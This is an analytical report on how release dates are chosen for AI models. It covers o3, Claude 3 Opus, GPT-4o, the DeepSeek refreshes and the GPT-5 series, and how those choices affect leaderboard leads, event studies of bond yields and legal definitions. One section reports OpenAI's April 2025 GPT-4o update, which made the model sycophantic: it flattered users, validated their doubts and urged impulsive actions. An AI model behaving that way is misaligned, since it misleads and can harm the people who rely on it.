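For Claude Opus 4.7, the announcement supports 16 April. The one-day difference for Claude Opus 4.6 is also worth checking, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February. That was the same day as Opus 4.6 by Wikipedia's date, but apparently a day later by Anthropic's.

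## Models with several defensible dates: o3, Claude 3 Opus, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The dates in use for each of the five models below are between 4 and 125 days apart.

| Model | Date | What happened | Epoch AI's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced it | Publication date |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | OpenAI released it | Version date |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | Date in the model's identifier | Version date |
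| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | Anthropic announced and released it | Publication date |
| Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | xAI published its post on Grok 3 | Publication date |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 April 2025 | A beta version reached the API | Version date of the beta |
| Grok 3 mini | 24 June 2025 | A version without the beta label followed | Version date |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Google released an experimental version | Publication and version date |
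| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | A preview version followed | Version date of the preview |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | The model reached general availability | Version date of the final model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Moonshot AI launched it | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot AI published the weights | – |

### o3: a lead of 55 days or 172

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, but did not release the model to everyone else for almost four months. The dates for its predecessor, o1, are closer together. It left preview in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024 and reached the API on 17 December.

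Epoch AI uses version dates for its list of record-setting models. This table shows what happens if o1 and o3 get their publication dates instead, with all other dates and the 1 September 2026 scores unchanged.

| Model | ECI | Start of lead, version dates | Days in the lead | Start of lead, publication dates for o1 and o3 | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | 12 September 2024 | 96 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
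| o1 | 142.67 | 17 December 2024 | 104 | 5 December 2024 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 144.63 | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Never leads | – |
| o3 | 147.06 | 16 April 2025 | 55 | 20 December 2024 | 172 |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 10 June 2025 | 58 | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro drops out because o3, with a higher score, now comes first. No other model beats o3 until o3-pro in June.

The typical lead hardly changes. There are 16 leaders after GPT-4 instead of 17, and the median completed lead falls from 48 to 47 days. But the longest lead since GPT-4 grows from 104 to 172 days. By version dates, Google takes first place in spring 2025 and OpenAI regains it 16 days later. With the two publication dates, OpenAI holds first place continuously from September 2024 until Gemini 3 Pro takes it in November 2025.

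The new date would also make progress look more sudden. With an April 2025 date, o3 is about 1.4 points above the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting reasoning models. Moving it to December 2024 would put it about six points above that line, well outside the 90% prediction interval.

The o3 of December was a different model from the o3 released in April, although all of the above assumes they were the same. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested both. The December model scored 75.7 percent at the cheaper of its two settings, while the released model scored 53 percent at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that the models were different and that it had tuned the released one for chat and other products. Epoch AI's o3 scores are all for versions with 16 April 2025 in their identifiers.

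A list of record-setters should keep the April date, since nobody knows what the December model would have scored on the whole index. The December date is still right for a study of what OpenAI's rivals knew. Alan Thompson's *Models Table* lists o3 in two rows, so it doesn't need a single date.

### Claude 3 Opus: a snapshot date mistaken for a release date

The full identifier of Claude 3 Opus ends in a date, 20240229. Developers put such *snapshot dates* in identifiers so that customers can keep using the same version after newer ones appear. A snapshot date usually marks the day the developer finalized that version, which may be weeks before the release.

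| Model | Snapshot date | Release date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 23 |

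Epoch AI's version dates match the release dates for the five later models. For Claude 3 Opus, the version date is the snapshot date, 29 February 2024. Anthropic announced the Claude 3 family and made Opus available on 4 March 2024, so 29 February is almost certainly wrong as a release date.

Correcting Claude 3 Opus's release date would extend GPT-4's lead from 352 to 356 days and shorten Claude 3 Opus's from 40 to 36. It would also move the change of leader from February to March, which would affect monthly counts.

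Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, has a snapshot date of 7 March, three days after the announcement and six days before Anthropic made the model available on 13 March. Epoch AI uses 7 March as the version date. A dataset built on snapshot dates would thus show two incorrect release dates for Claude 3 models, 29 February and 7 March.

A snapshot date can still help settle a disputed release date if other evidence supports it. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) had to choose between 20 and 21 June 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, their study of bond yields around AI releases. Anthropic's post is dated 21 June, but their July 2026 revision uses 20 June, citing the snapshot date in the model's identifier and a Google Cloud announcement from that day. The announcement is the stronger evidence because it shows that customers already knew about the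 model.

### Grok 3 mini: when the date decides the category

xAI presented Grok 3 and its smaller version, Grok 3 mini, together in February 2025. It held a livestream on 17 February and published a post dated 19 February. Epoch AI takes Grok 3's publication date from the livestream and Grok 3 mini's from the post, so two models from one launch appear two days apart.

The gap is much larger in Epoch AI's September table, which has only one date per model. The table dates Grok 3 to 9 April, when its beta reached the API. Grok 3 mini's beta reached the API the same day, but the table dates that model to 24 June, 76 days later.

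The September table doesn't follow a consistent rule for models with several versions. It uses the later date for Grok 3 mini and for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it uses 5 June, the date of the preview, although the final model came out on 17 June. To find the first day of access, a user has to look up the earliest row for each model in the longer table.

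Neither Grok model comes close to the overall record on any of these dates, because o1 had already scored higher in December 2024. The dates do matter for Epoch AI's separate frontier for non-reasoning models, which ends with GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Neither model is among the seven named exceptions to that cutoff, so they count as reasoning models if dated to April and June, while their February dates would put them before the cutoff.

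Epoch AI would presumably then add Grok 3 mini to the exceptions, since it tested the model at low and high reasoning effort. But Grok 3 would stay in the non-reasoning group with a score of 139.07, so GPT-4.5, which came ten days later and scored 137.63, would no longer set a record there. Using Grok 3's announcement date instead of its API date would therefore put xAI at the end of the trend instead of OpenAI.

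### Gemini 2.5 Pro: experimental, preview and final

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The preview that Epoch AI dates to 31 March has 03-25 in its identifier, which suggests that Google changed the terms of access rather than the model. Google released two more previews, in May and June, before making the model generally available on 17 June.

Three rules give three lengths for o1's time in the lead:

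| Date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model that overtakes o1 | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025, experimental version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| 31 March 2025, preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| 17 June 2025, general availability | o3 | 120 days |

By the time Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available, o3 and o3-pro had come out with higher scores, so a strict rule would remove Gemini 2.5 Pro from the list of leaders.

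The best date for a list of record-setters is 25 March, because outside developers could already test the experimental version, which Epoch AI marks as available through the API. Andrews and Farboodi also use this date. The June date is more useful for studying large businesses, which may not build a product on a model that its developer still calls experimental.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: open-weight before the weights were out

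Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. For the 12 days in between, it had promised the weights but not released them. Customers could send the model requests, but nobody outside Moonshot AI could download it, study its internals or remove its safeguards. Artificial Analysis already ranked it with open-weight models during that period.

Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 the same way, publishing the weights 11 days after launch. Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to its launch on 16 July 2026. If it treats Kimi K3.1 Pro the same way, it will date the model to 23 October.

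The choice of release date affects estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Kimi K3.1 Pro launched 52 days later and its weights came out after 64 days, which makes the lag almost a quarter longer. The longer figure is the right one for researchers asking when a capability became available beyond any company's control. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro runs to 3 December, so it doesn't depend on the model's own release date.

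### Models offered only to selected users

Some models have no ordinary release date. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it conceded that the new model was less capable than Mythos. A list of publicly available models would therefore have missed Anthropic's most capable known model.

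The data behind Epoch AI's study of lead lengths include a row for an early version of Mythos Preview, but the row has no date, developer or ECI score. The September table has no row for Mythos. METR's time-horizon results include an early version, so the model is in METR's record of the frontier but not in Epoch AI's.

One such row could change whether several other models count as setting a record. If Mythos Preview had entered the index with a date in early April and a score above 162.48, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Fable 5 would have set a record.

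Epoch AI does have an "Unreleased" label, but it covers quite different cases:

- Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has a date, 8 May 2026, but no score.
- Meta's Llama 2-34B has both, and the date is the day Meta released the other Llama 2 models. In the September table, it appears under "Other release", although Meta never released it.
- Grok 4 Heavy has the label even though its identifier shows that someone tested it through a web app. Epoch AI has a separate label for models that people can use online but not through an API, and applies it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

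Anyone counting releases from this table should filter by access first, then check the unreleased models individually.

A dataset can leave out restricted models, date them from their announcement, or date them from the first outside access. Leaving them out suits a study of what customers could buy, and the announcement date suits a study of competition. The date of first outside access is the most relevant for risk, but companies don't always publish it.

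A dataset also needs to define access. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its public release, and that the British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before it came out. Few people would call those tests releases. A programme in which selected companies use a model for their own work is closer to a release, even if it has fewer participants than a public preview. A separate column for restricted access, with its own start date, would keep both kinds of access out of the release date.

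### What a wrong date can cost an event study

An *event study* compares what happened around chosen dates with what happened on other days. Andrews and Farboodi used one to ask whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. In theory, if investors expect AI to make people much richer, or fear it will kill them, they have less reason to save for the distant future, so long-term interest rates should rise.

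In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They chose companies with models in the top ten of the Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, on 29 June 2025. They included major updates to each company's flagship line in 2023 and 2024. They took release dates from the companies' websites, except for DeepSeek V2, where they found no announcement on the site and used a post on X. This gave 18 releases on 17 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

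They then measured how US government bond yields changed from 5 trading days before each release to 5 days after, and again with 15 days on each side. To see whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 random sets of dates.

Long-term yields fell, with a median decline of more than 0.1 percentage points for most maturities in the 15-day window. For 30-year bonds, the *p*-value was 0.038, so random dates produced a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time. The shorter window gave weaker evidence, with a *p*-value of 0.064. In both windows, yields moved about as much as they did at other times, but more consistently downwards.

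Under a simple economic model, such a fall means that investors began to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge other explanations.

To test the result, they dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates, partly because the GPT-4 release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They also drew their random dates from days with other scheduled news, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology companies' earnings. They controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and analyzed 2023 and 2024 separately. Yields still fell in these tests, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The results for 2024 alone were only marginally significant, and only for part of the window.

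Dropping a date shows whether the result depends on that event. It doesn't show what would happen if the event had another defensible date. The July 2026 revision gives some idea of how large such changes can be, because Andrews and Farboodi re-dated or replaced three releases:

| Release | September 2025 version | July 2026 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1.5 | 28 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 48 days later |
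| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview | 84 days earlier |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 30 January 2025, as Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 days later |

In each case the old and new dates are more than 30 trading days apart, so their 15-day windows don't share a single day. The study now examines entirely different price movements for these releases. The four-day error in Claude 3 Opus's date would have mattered far less, since it amounts to only two trading days. (Both versions use the correct date, 4 March.)

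If a wrong date falls in a period with no effect of its own, the cost to an average is easy to calculate. With *n* events, of which *m* have the wrong date,

expected measured effect = true effect × (*n* − *m*) / *n*.

If 3 of 17 dates were wrong and each release really lowered yields by 0.10 percentage points, the estimated average fall would be about 0.08 points and harder to distinguish from chance. An advantage of the median used in the September 2025 version is that it is less sensitive to a few wrong dates.

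The re-dating also changed how clustered the releases appear. The earlier version has three releases in December 2024 (o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3). The revision has none, partly because it leaves out DeepSeek, and it has a 140-day gap between o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI announced o3 during that gap, but neither version includes the announcement. The revision also omits o3's April release, although it includes o3-mini and GPT-4.1.

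This omission could matter, since the study looks for days when investors learned something about the pace of AI progress. Because 20 December falls outside every 15-day window in the revision, any reaction to o3 would count as ordinary market movement. But the date falls inside the 30-day window before Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the reaction would be attributed to the wrong model.

The revised dates seem to follow more than one rule. The new dates for Grok 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 are closer to when ordinary users got access. But Gemini 1.5 Pro keeps its announcement date of 15 February 2024, while the first version Epoch AI scored is dated 14 May. For a study of investors, the earlier announcement date of Grok 1.5 seems better, unless investors learned something new from the later release.

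Despite these changes, the revision again found that long-term yields fell. It covers 30 release dates from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. With a 15-day window and a correction for testing many bonds at once, the *p*-value was 0.039 when Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each year. It was 0.080 when they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data in time. With a 30-day window, neither result was significant. Since the companies, years and statistical method changed along with the dates, the agreement between the versions is only indirect evidence that the choice of dates doesn't affect the finding.

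A longer window tolerates small errors in dates, but when releases are frequent, the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, while the study period has about 800, so the average trading day belongs to more than two windows. The revision uses a regression to divide each day's movement among the overlapping releases, assuming that their effects are similar and add up.

The revision also uses dates to classify releases as good news for AI progress or not. A release counts as good news if forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner after a window around the release than before it. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news dates and showed no significant change around the other 13. Moving a release's date by seven weeks could put the release in the other group.

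Open-weight models make choosing a date even harder. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. To include a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro in such a study, researchers would have to decide whether investors react when the company promises the weights or when it publishes them.

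### Which date suits which question

| Question | Date to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When did rivals and investors learn of the model? | First announcement | o3: 20 December 2024 |
| When did a model set a record? | First public access to the version tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 25 March 2025 |
| When could cautious businesses rely on it? | General availability | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 June 2025 |
| When did its developer lose control of copies? | Weights date | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 4 November 2026 |
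| When did outsiders first use it for real work? | Start of restricted access, if known | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Which version did someone test? | Snapshot date | Claude 3 Opus: 29 February 2024 |

When a model has two defensible dates, the simplest check is to run the analysis with each. This matters most when the dates are further apart than the period being measured. A four-day difference has little effect on a yearly count, but it can change whether two companies' releases fall in the same week.

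## Point releases and unannounced updates: GPT-4o, DeepSeek's dated refreshes and the GPT-5 series

A release date applies to one version of a model, and developers often replace that version later. They may retrain the model, adjust its behaviour, or add smaller or stronger variants. Some of these changes come with a new version number, some with only a new date in the technical identifier, and some with neither. Anyone who maintains a release dataset has to decide which changes count as new releases.

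### GPT-4o: five versions with one publication date

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Epoch AI lists five versions of it, all with the publication date 13 May 2024, although their version dates run to March 2025. GPT-4o therefore counts as one release by publication date and five by version date.

OpenAI's own log of changes, mostly to ChatGPT, matches those five versions only in part. This table combines Epoch AI's versions with the updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026):

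| Date | Change to GPT-4o | Version in Epoch AI's table |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launch | Yes, ECI 128.80 |
| 6 August 2024 | New version in the API | Yes, ECI 129.05 |
| 12 August 2024 | ChatGPT update that users tended to prefer | No |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | No |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing | Yes, ECI 129.36 |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent training data | Yes, no score |
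| 27 March 2025 | Better coding and instruction-following | Yes, no score |
| 25 April 2025 | Update that OpenAI soon withdrew | No |
| 29 April 2025 | Return to the previous version | No |

OpenAI's log lists six updates to GPT-4o up to 25 April 2025. A week later, OpenAI said it had made five "major" updates, without naming them. The log also has an entry for October 2024, when OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use canvas, a shared editor for text and code. That could count as a seventh update or as a new feature of ChatGPT.

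The updates differed a lot in size. OpenAI described the 12 August 2024 update as "not a new frontier-class model" and admitted that it couldn't explain exactly how the responses had changed. The January 2025 update moved the model's training data cutoff forward seven months, from November 2023 to June 2024.

OpenAI first announced the March 2025 update to GPT-4o in a post on X, as Willison noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025). The new version debuted in second place on the user-rated leaderboard LM Arena, behind Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI's page *GPT-4o (Mar 2025)* gives the version its own release date, 27 March 2025, but no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so it can't appear in a list of models that set a record on that index.

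Across the three versions with scores, the score rose only 0.56 points between May and November 2024. Each score has a 90% interval more than six points wide, so the versions may have been equally capable.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

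OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release notes date the update to 25 April and its reversal to 29 April. The new version was fully in place for only about three days, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

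The change came from training, in which OpenAI had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Results looked good in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

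OpenAI later wrote that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on 25 April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that day that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The model kept its name, and Epoch AI's table has no row for the update. A dataset built from names or benchmark scores would miss one of the best-known changes in a chatbot's behaviour.

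The reversal is also awkward to count because it changed which model users had without introducing a new one. A study of what users experienced needs the dates of both the update and the reversal, while a count of new models should include at most the update.

OpenAI's release notes sometimes record the withdrawal of an update but not its deployment. For example, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini after its monitoring found an increase in flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to adjust the length of responses.

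### DeepSeek's dated refreshes

DeepSeek often keeps a model's name and adds a date to its identifier. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 followed on 28 May. Epoch AI's separate scores for these versions make it possible to compare refreshes with models that received a new number:

| Change | New number? | Earlier ECI | Later ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 to March 2025 | No | 133.12 | 137.08 | 3.96 |
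| DeepSeek-R1, January to May 2025 | No | 139.72 | 141.97 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April to August 2026 | No | 149.24 | 155.18 | 5.94 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Yes | 150.00 | 149.63 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Yes | 149.63 | 153.31 | 3.68 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Yes | 153.31 | 156.49 | 3.18 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Yes | 156.49 | 158.67 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 158.67 | 161.06 | 2.39 |

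The V4-Pro refresh gained more than any of the numbered steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, and the intervals of its two versions don't overlap. Time explains part of the difference, because 111 days passed between the two V4-Pro versions and only 28 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But a refresh also gained more than a renamed version within DeepSeek's V3 line. In the data for Epoch AI's study of lead lengths, the March 2025 refresh added 4.04 points to V3, and the renamed V3.1 added another 1.68 five months later.

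DeepSeek updated V4 in two steps, starting on 31 July 2026, when it replaced V4-Flash, the smaller model, in its API. The new version has the same structure and size as the April preview, but DeepSeek had retrained it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026). DeepSeek also published the weights that day (Willison, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, 2026). People who used DeepSeek's app or website saw no change. The new Flash scored 154.35 on the ECI, so for the next 13 days DeepSeek's small model scored about five points higher than its flagship.

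On 13 August, DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro, this time in the app, on the website and in the API together. DeepSeek (2026) called it a general availability release and told developers that the model names were unchanged. The company explained in its Chinese change log, *更新日志* (2026), that `deepseek-v4-pro` now pointed to the latest version. A developer who had built a product on the preview would therefore have switched models without editing any code.

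The release was easy to miss or misdate. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, linked to a reseller's page because DeepSeek had no obvious announcement. The post is dated 12 August, a day earlier than the date in the model's name, probably because of the time difference between California and China. The model was at first available only through the API, and Willison later added that the weights were out.

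DeepSeek also introduced peak and off-peak rates, and the peak price for cached input (text that the system has recently processed) rose twelvefold, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Off-peak rates are half the peak rates, so the off-peak price rose sixfold. The new prices took effect on 16 August at 16:00 UTC, three days after the model's release, so a study of AI prices would need to use that date instead of the release date.

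The same name can also refer to different models at different companies. Tencent Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's models, offered the new V4-Flash on 31 July but kept serving the preview under the name `deepseek-v4-flash` and postponed the automatic upgrade. Two testers who used that name through different companies in early August could have tested different models.

Older names have come to refer to different models. In Epoch AI's table, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` are identifiers for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. DeepSeek later redirected both names to V4-Flash before retiring them on 24 July 2026, according to the newsletter *DeepSeek V4 gets real*. By 13 November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) referred to a model as `deepseek-flash`, without a version number.

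### The GPT-5 series by date

OpenAI's GPT-5 series has seven version numbers and many variants. Pro models spend longer on a problem, Codex models specialize in programming, and mini and nano models are smaller. Instant is the quicker chat version. This table gives the version dates and scores from Epoch AI's September data, plus five Codex models that appear only in its longer table, without scores:

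| Date | Models (ECI) |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.00), GPT-5 mini (145.91), GPT-5 nano (141.11) |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex (no score) |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150.29) |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini (no scores) |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (149.63) |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (no score) |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (153.31), GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) |
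| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Codex (no score) |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (156.49), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) |
| 17 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini (149.33), GPT-5.4 nano (146.29) |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (158.67), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (143.56) |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06), GPT-5.6 Terra (158.86), GPT-5.6 Luna (156.21) |

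OpenAI launched GPT-5 in three sizes on 7 August 2025, so a dataset could count the launch as one event or three. GPT-5.4 also came in several sizes, but OpenAI released the two small ones 12 days after the others, so the family has two release dates in the table.

Some of the dates are debatable. GPT-5 Pro is dated 7 October 2025, but OpenAI offered some paying ChatGPT users "GPT-5 Thinking Pro" at the August launch. If that was the same model, the October date marks its arrival in the API. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the date comes before API access. Epoch AI dates the model to 5 February 2026 and marks it as available through the API, but Willison (2026) pointed out that day that it was available only in OpenAI's Codex app and not yet in the API.

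GPT-5.3 is hard to date because the series has no model with just that name. Besides the Codex model, OpenAI's release notes list a GPT-5.3 Instant from 3 March 2026. Someone who excludes specialized coding models would date GPT-5.3 to that day, two days before GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's release notes are also incomplete. They have no launch entries for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, three of the seven version numbers, but they include GPT-5-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.3 Instant, which are missing from both of Epoch AI's tables.

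### Four rules for point releases

There are four simple ways to decide which of these models are new events:

1. Count every version that has its own row.
2. Go by names only, and count a new event when the version number changes. Suffixes such as Pro or mini don't matter.
3. Count at most one event per developer per day.
4. Count only changes above a score threshold. Here, a version has to score at least one point higher than the last version that counted. The series starts with GPT-5, and if several versions qualify on one day, only the best one counts.

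| Rule | Events among the 18 scored models | Average gap in days | Events with the five unscored Codex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Names only | 7 | 56 | 7 |
| One per developer per day | 10 | 37 | 14 |
| At least one point higher | 5 | 65 | Unknown |

The five events under the score rule are GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Counting every version is best for anyone who needs to know exactly which model produced a result, such as a safety researcher who wants to repeat a test. It also keeps the most information, since users can merge rows later but can't recover missing ones. But the total depends on how finely the list-keeper divides the models, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI worked faster. Adding GPT-5-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.3 Instant would raise the count from 23 to 25. OpenAI's release notes also describe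 five changes to Instant models under unchanged names between October 2025 and May 2026, including one that only altered the system prompt. Counting those too would bring the total to 30.

Counting model names requires no test scores, and later rescoring can't change the count. It also matches what most customers and journalists mean by a new model. But companies choose names partly for marketing. A count of names includes GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5, but leaves out the V4-Pro refresh, which gained almost six points. A company could double its count by numbering its updates differently. This makes the count risky for comparing companies, and more useful for following one company whose naming habits stay the same.

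The daily rule suits research on whether companies time their launches in response to one another. A family of three models usually results from one decision to launch, so it shouldn't count as three separate releases. However, the rule counts staggered launches as multiple events. GPT-5.4 counts as two events because its small versions came later, while the three GPT-5.6 models count as one. The rule also depends on exact dates. The Codex versions of GPT-5.1 are dated one day before GPT-5.1 itself, which turns what may have been a single launch into two events. Moving GPT-5 Pro to the August launch would reduce the count for the scored models from ten to nine.

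A score threshold is the best choice for measuring progress in capability, because names and staggered launches don't affect it. It would count the V4-Pro refresh and exclude GPT-5.1. The number of events depends on how large a score increase is required. Accepting any increase would add GPT-5 Pro and give six events, while requiring a two-point increase would remove GPT-5.3 Codex and leave four.

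Which models count also depends on which ones are compared. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't count in the table because it scored 0.65 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro. Without the Pro models, the total is still five, but GPT-5.6 Sol replaces GPT-5.4, which no longer counts because it beat GPT-5.3 Codex by only 0.27 points.

The rule's main weakness is that it misses changes in price and behaviour, and no margin can fix that. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its family, scored 156.21 in July 2026, almost exactly what GPT-5.3 Codex had scored when it set the record five months earlier. A cheap model with that score could matter a great deal to customers, but the rule doesn't count Luna. The rule would also miss DeepSeek's twelvefold price rise if it had come without a new model. Benchmark scores can also miss changes in behaviour. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant addressed problems of tone and relevance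 that "don't always show up in benchmarks", and the sycophantic GPT-4o had looked good on OpenAI's own tests.

Dataset maintainers don't have to choose one of these rules if they give each version its own row and let users group the rows to suit their question. A column for the kind of change would distinguish retraining from changes to prices, settings and system prompts.

### Changes that no rule can count

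All four rules start from a list of known changes, so they all miss unannounced updates. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. Yet on 10 January 2026 it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also reduced the time at a third setting, Extended, by mistake. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and described all these changes in a note dated the same day.

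For 25 days, customers who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before from a model with the same name and number. Few datasets would count this change of settings as a release. But it could lower the model's scores in tests run in ChatGPT during those weeks, and a dataset that omitted the change would contain no explanation for the drop.

Outsiders can sometimes detect unannounced updates by giving a model the same questions every week and comparing the answers. Dated identifiers also help, as long as the developer keeps the model behind each one fixed. Neither method reveals every update, so even a count of every known version is a minimum.

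## How laws define a frontier model and its release

A company needs to know whether a law covers its model and from what day, so lawmakers have had to define what a frontier model is and what counts as releasing one. The definitions in the European Union, California and New York all start from training computation. Although lawmakers wrote them for regulation, they contain most of what a dataset of releases needs: an inclusion rule, a way to treat new versions and a date.

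### The EU's threshold

The strictest rules for models in the EU's AI Act apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. Their providers have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Models in this group have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to judge, so under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

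The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not roll back any rules already in force. The amended text keeps the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP presumption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, which it enforces. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

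A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a model just above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023. The company's duties continue during the review and end if the Commission accepts the argument. A dataset that followed the law would therefore need an end date for some models' status, whereas Epoch AI's top-*N* flag is permanent.

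The threshold also sets a deadline for notifying the Commission that can fall long before a model's release. A company must notify it within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute to within 30 percent before the main training run starts.

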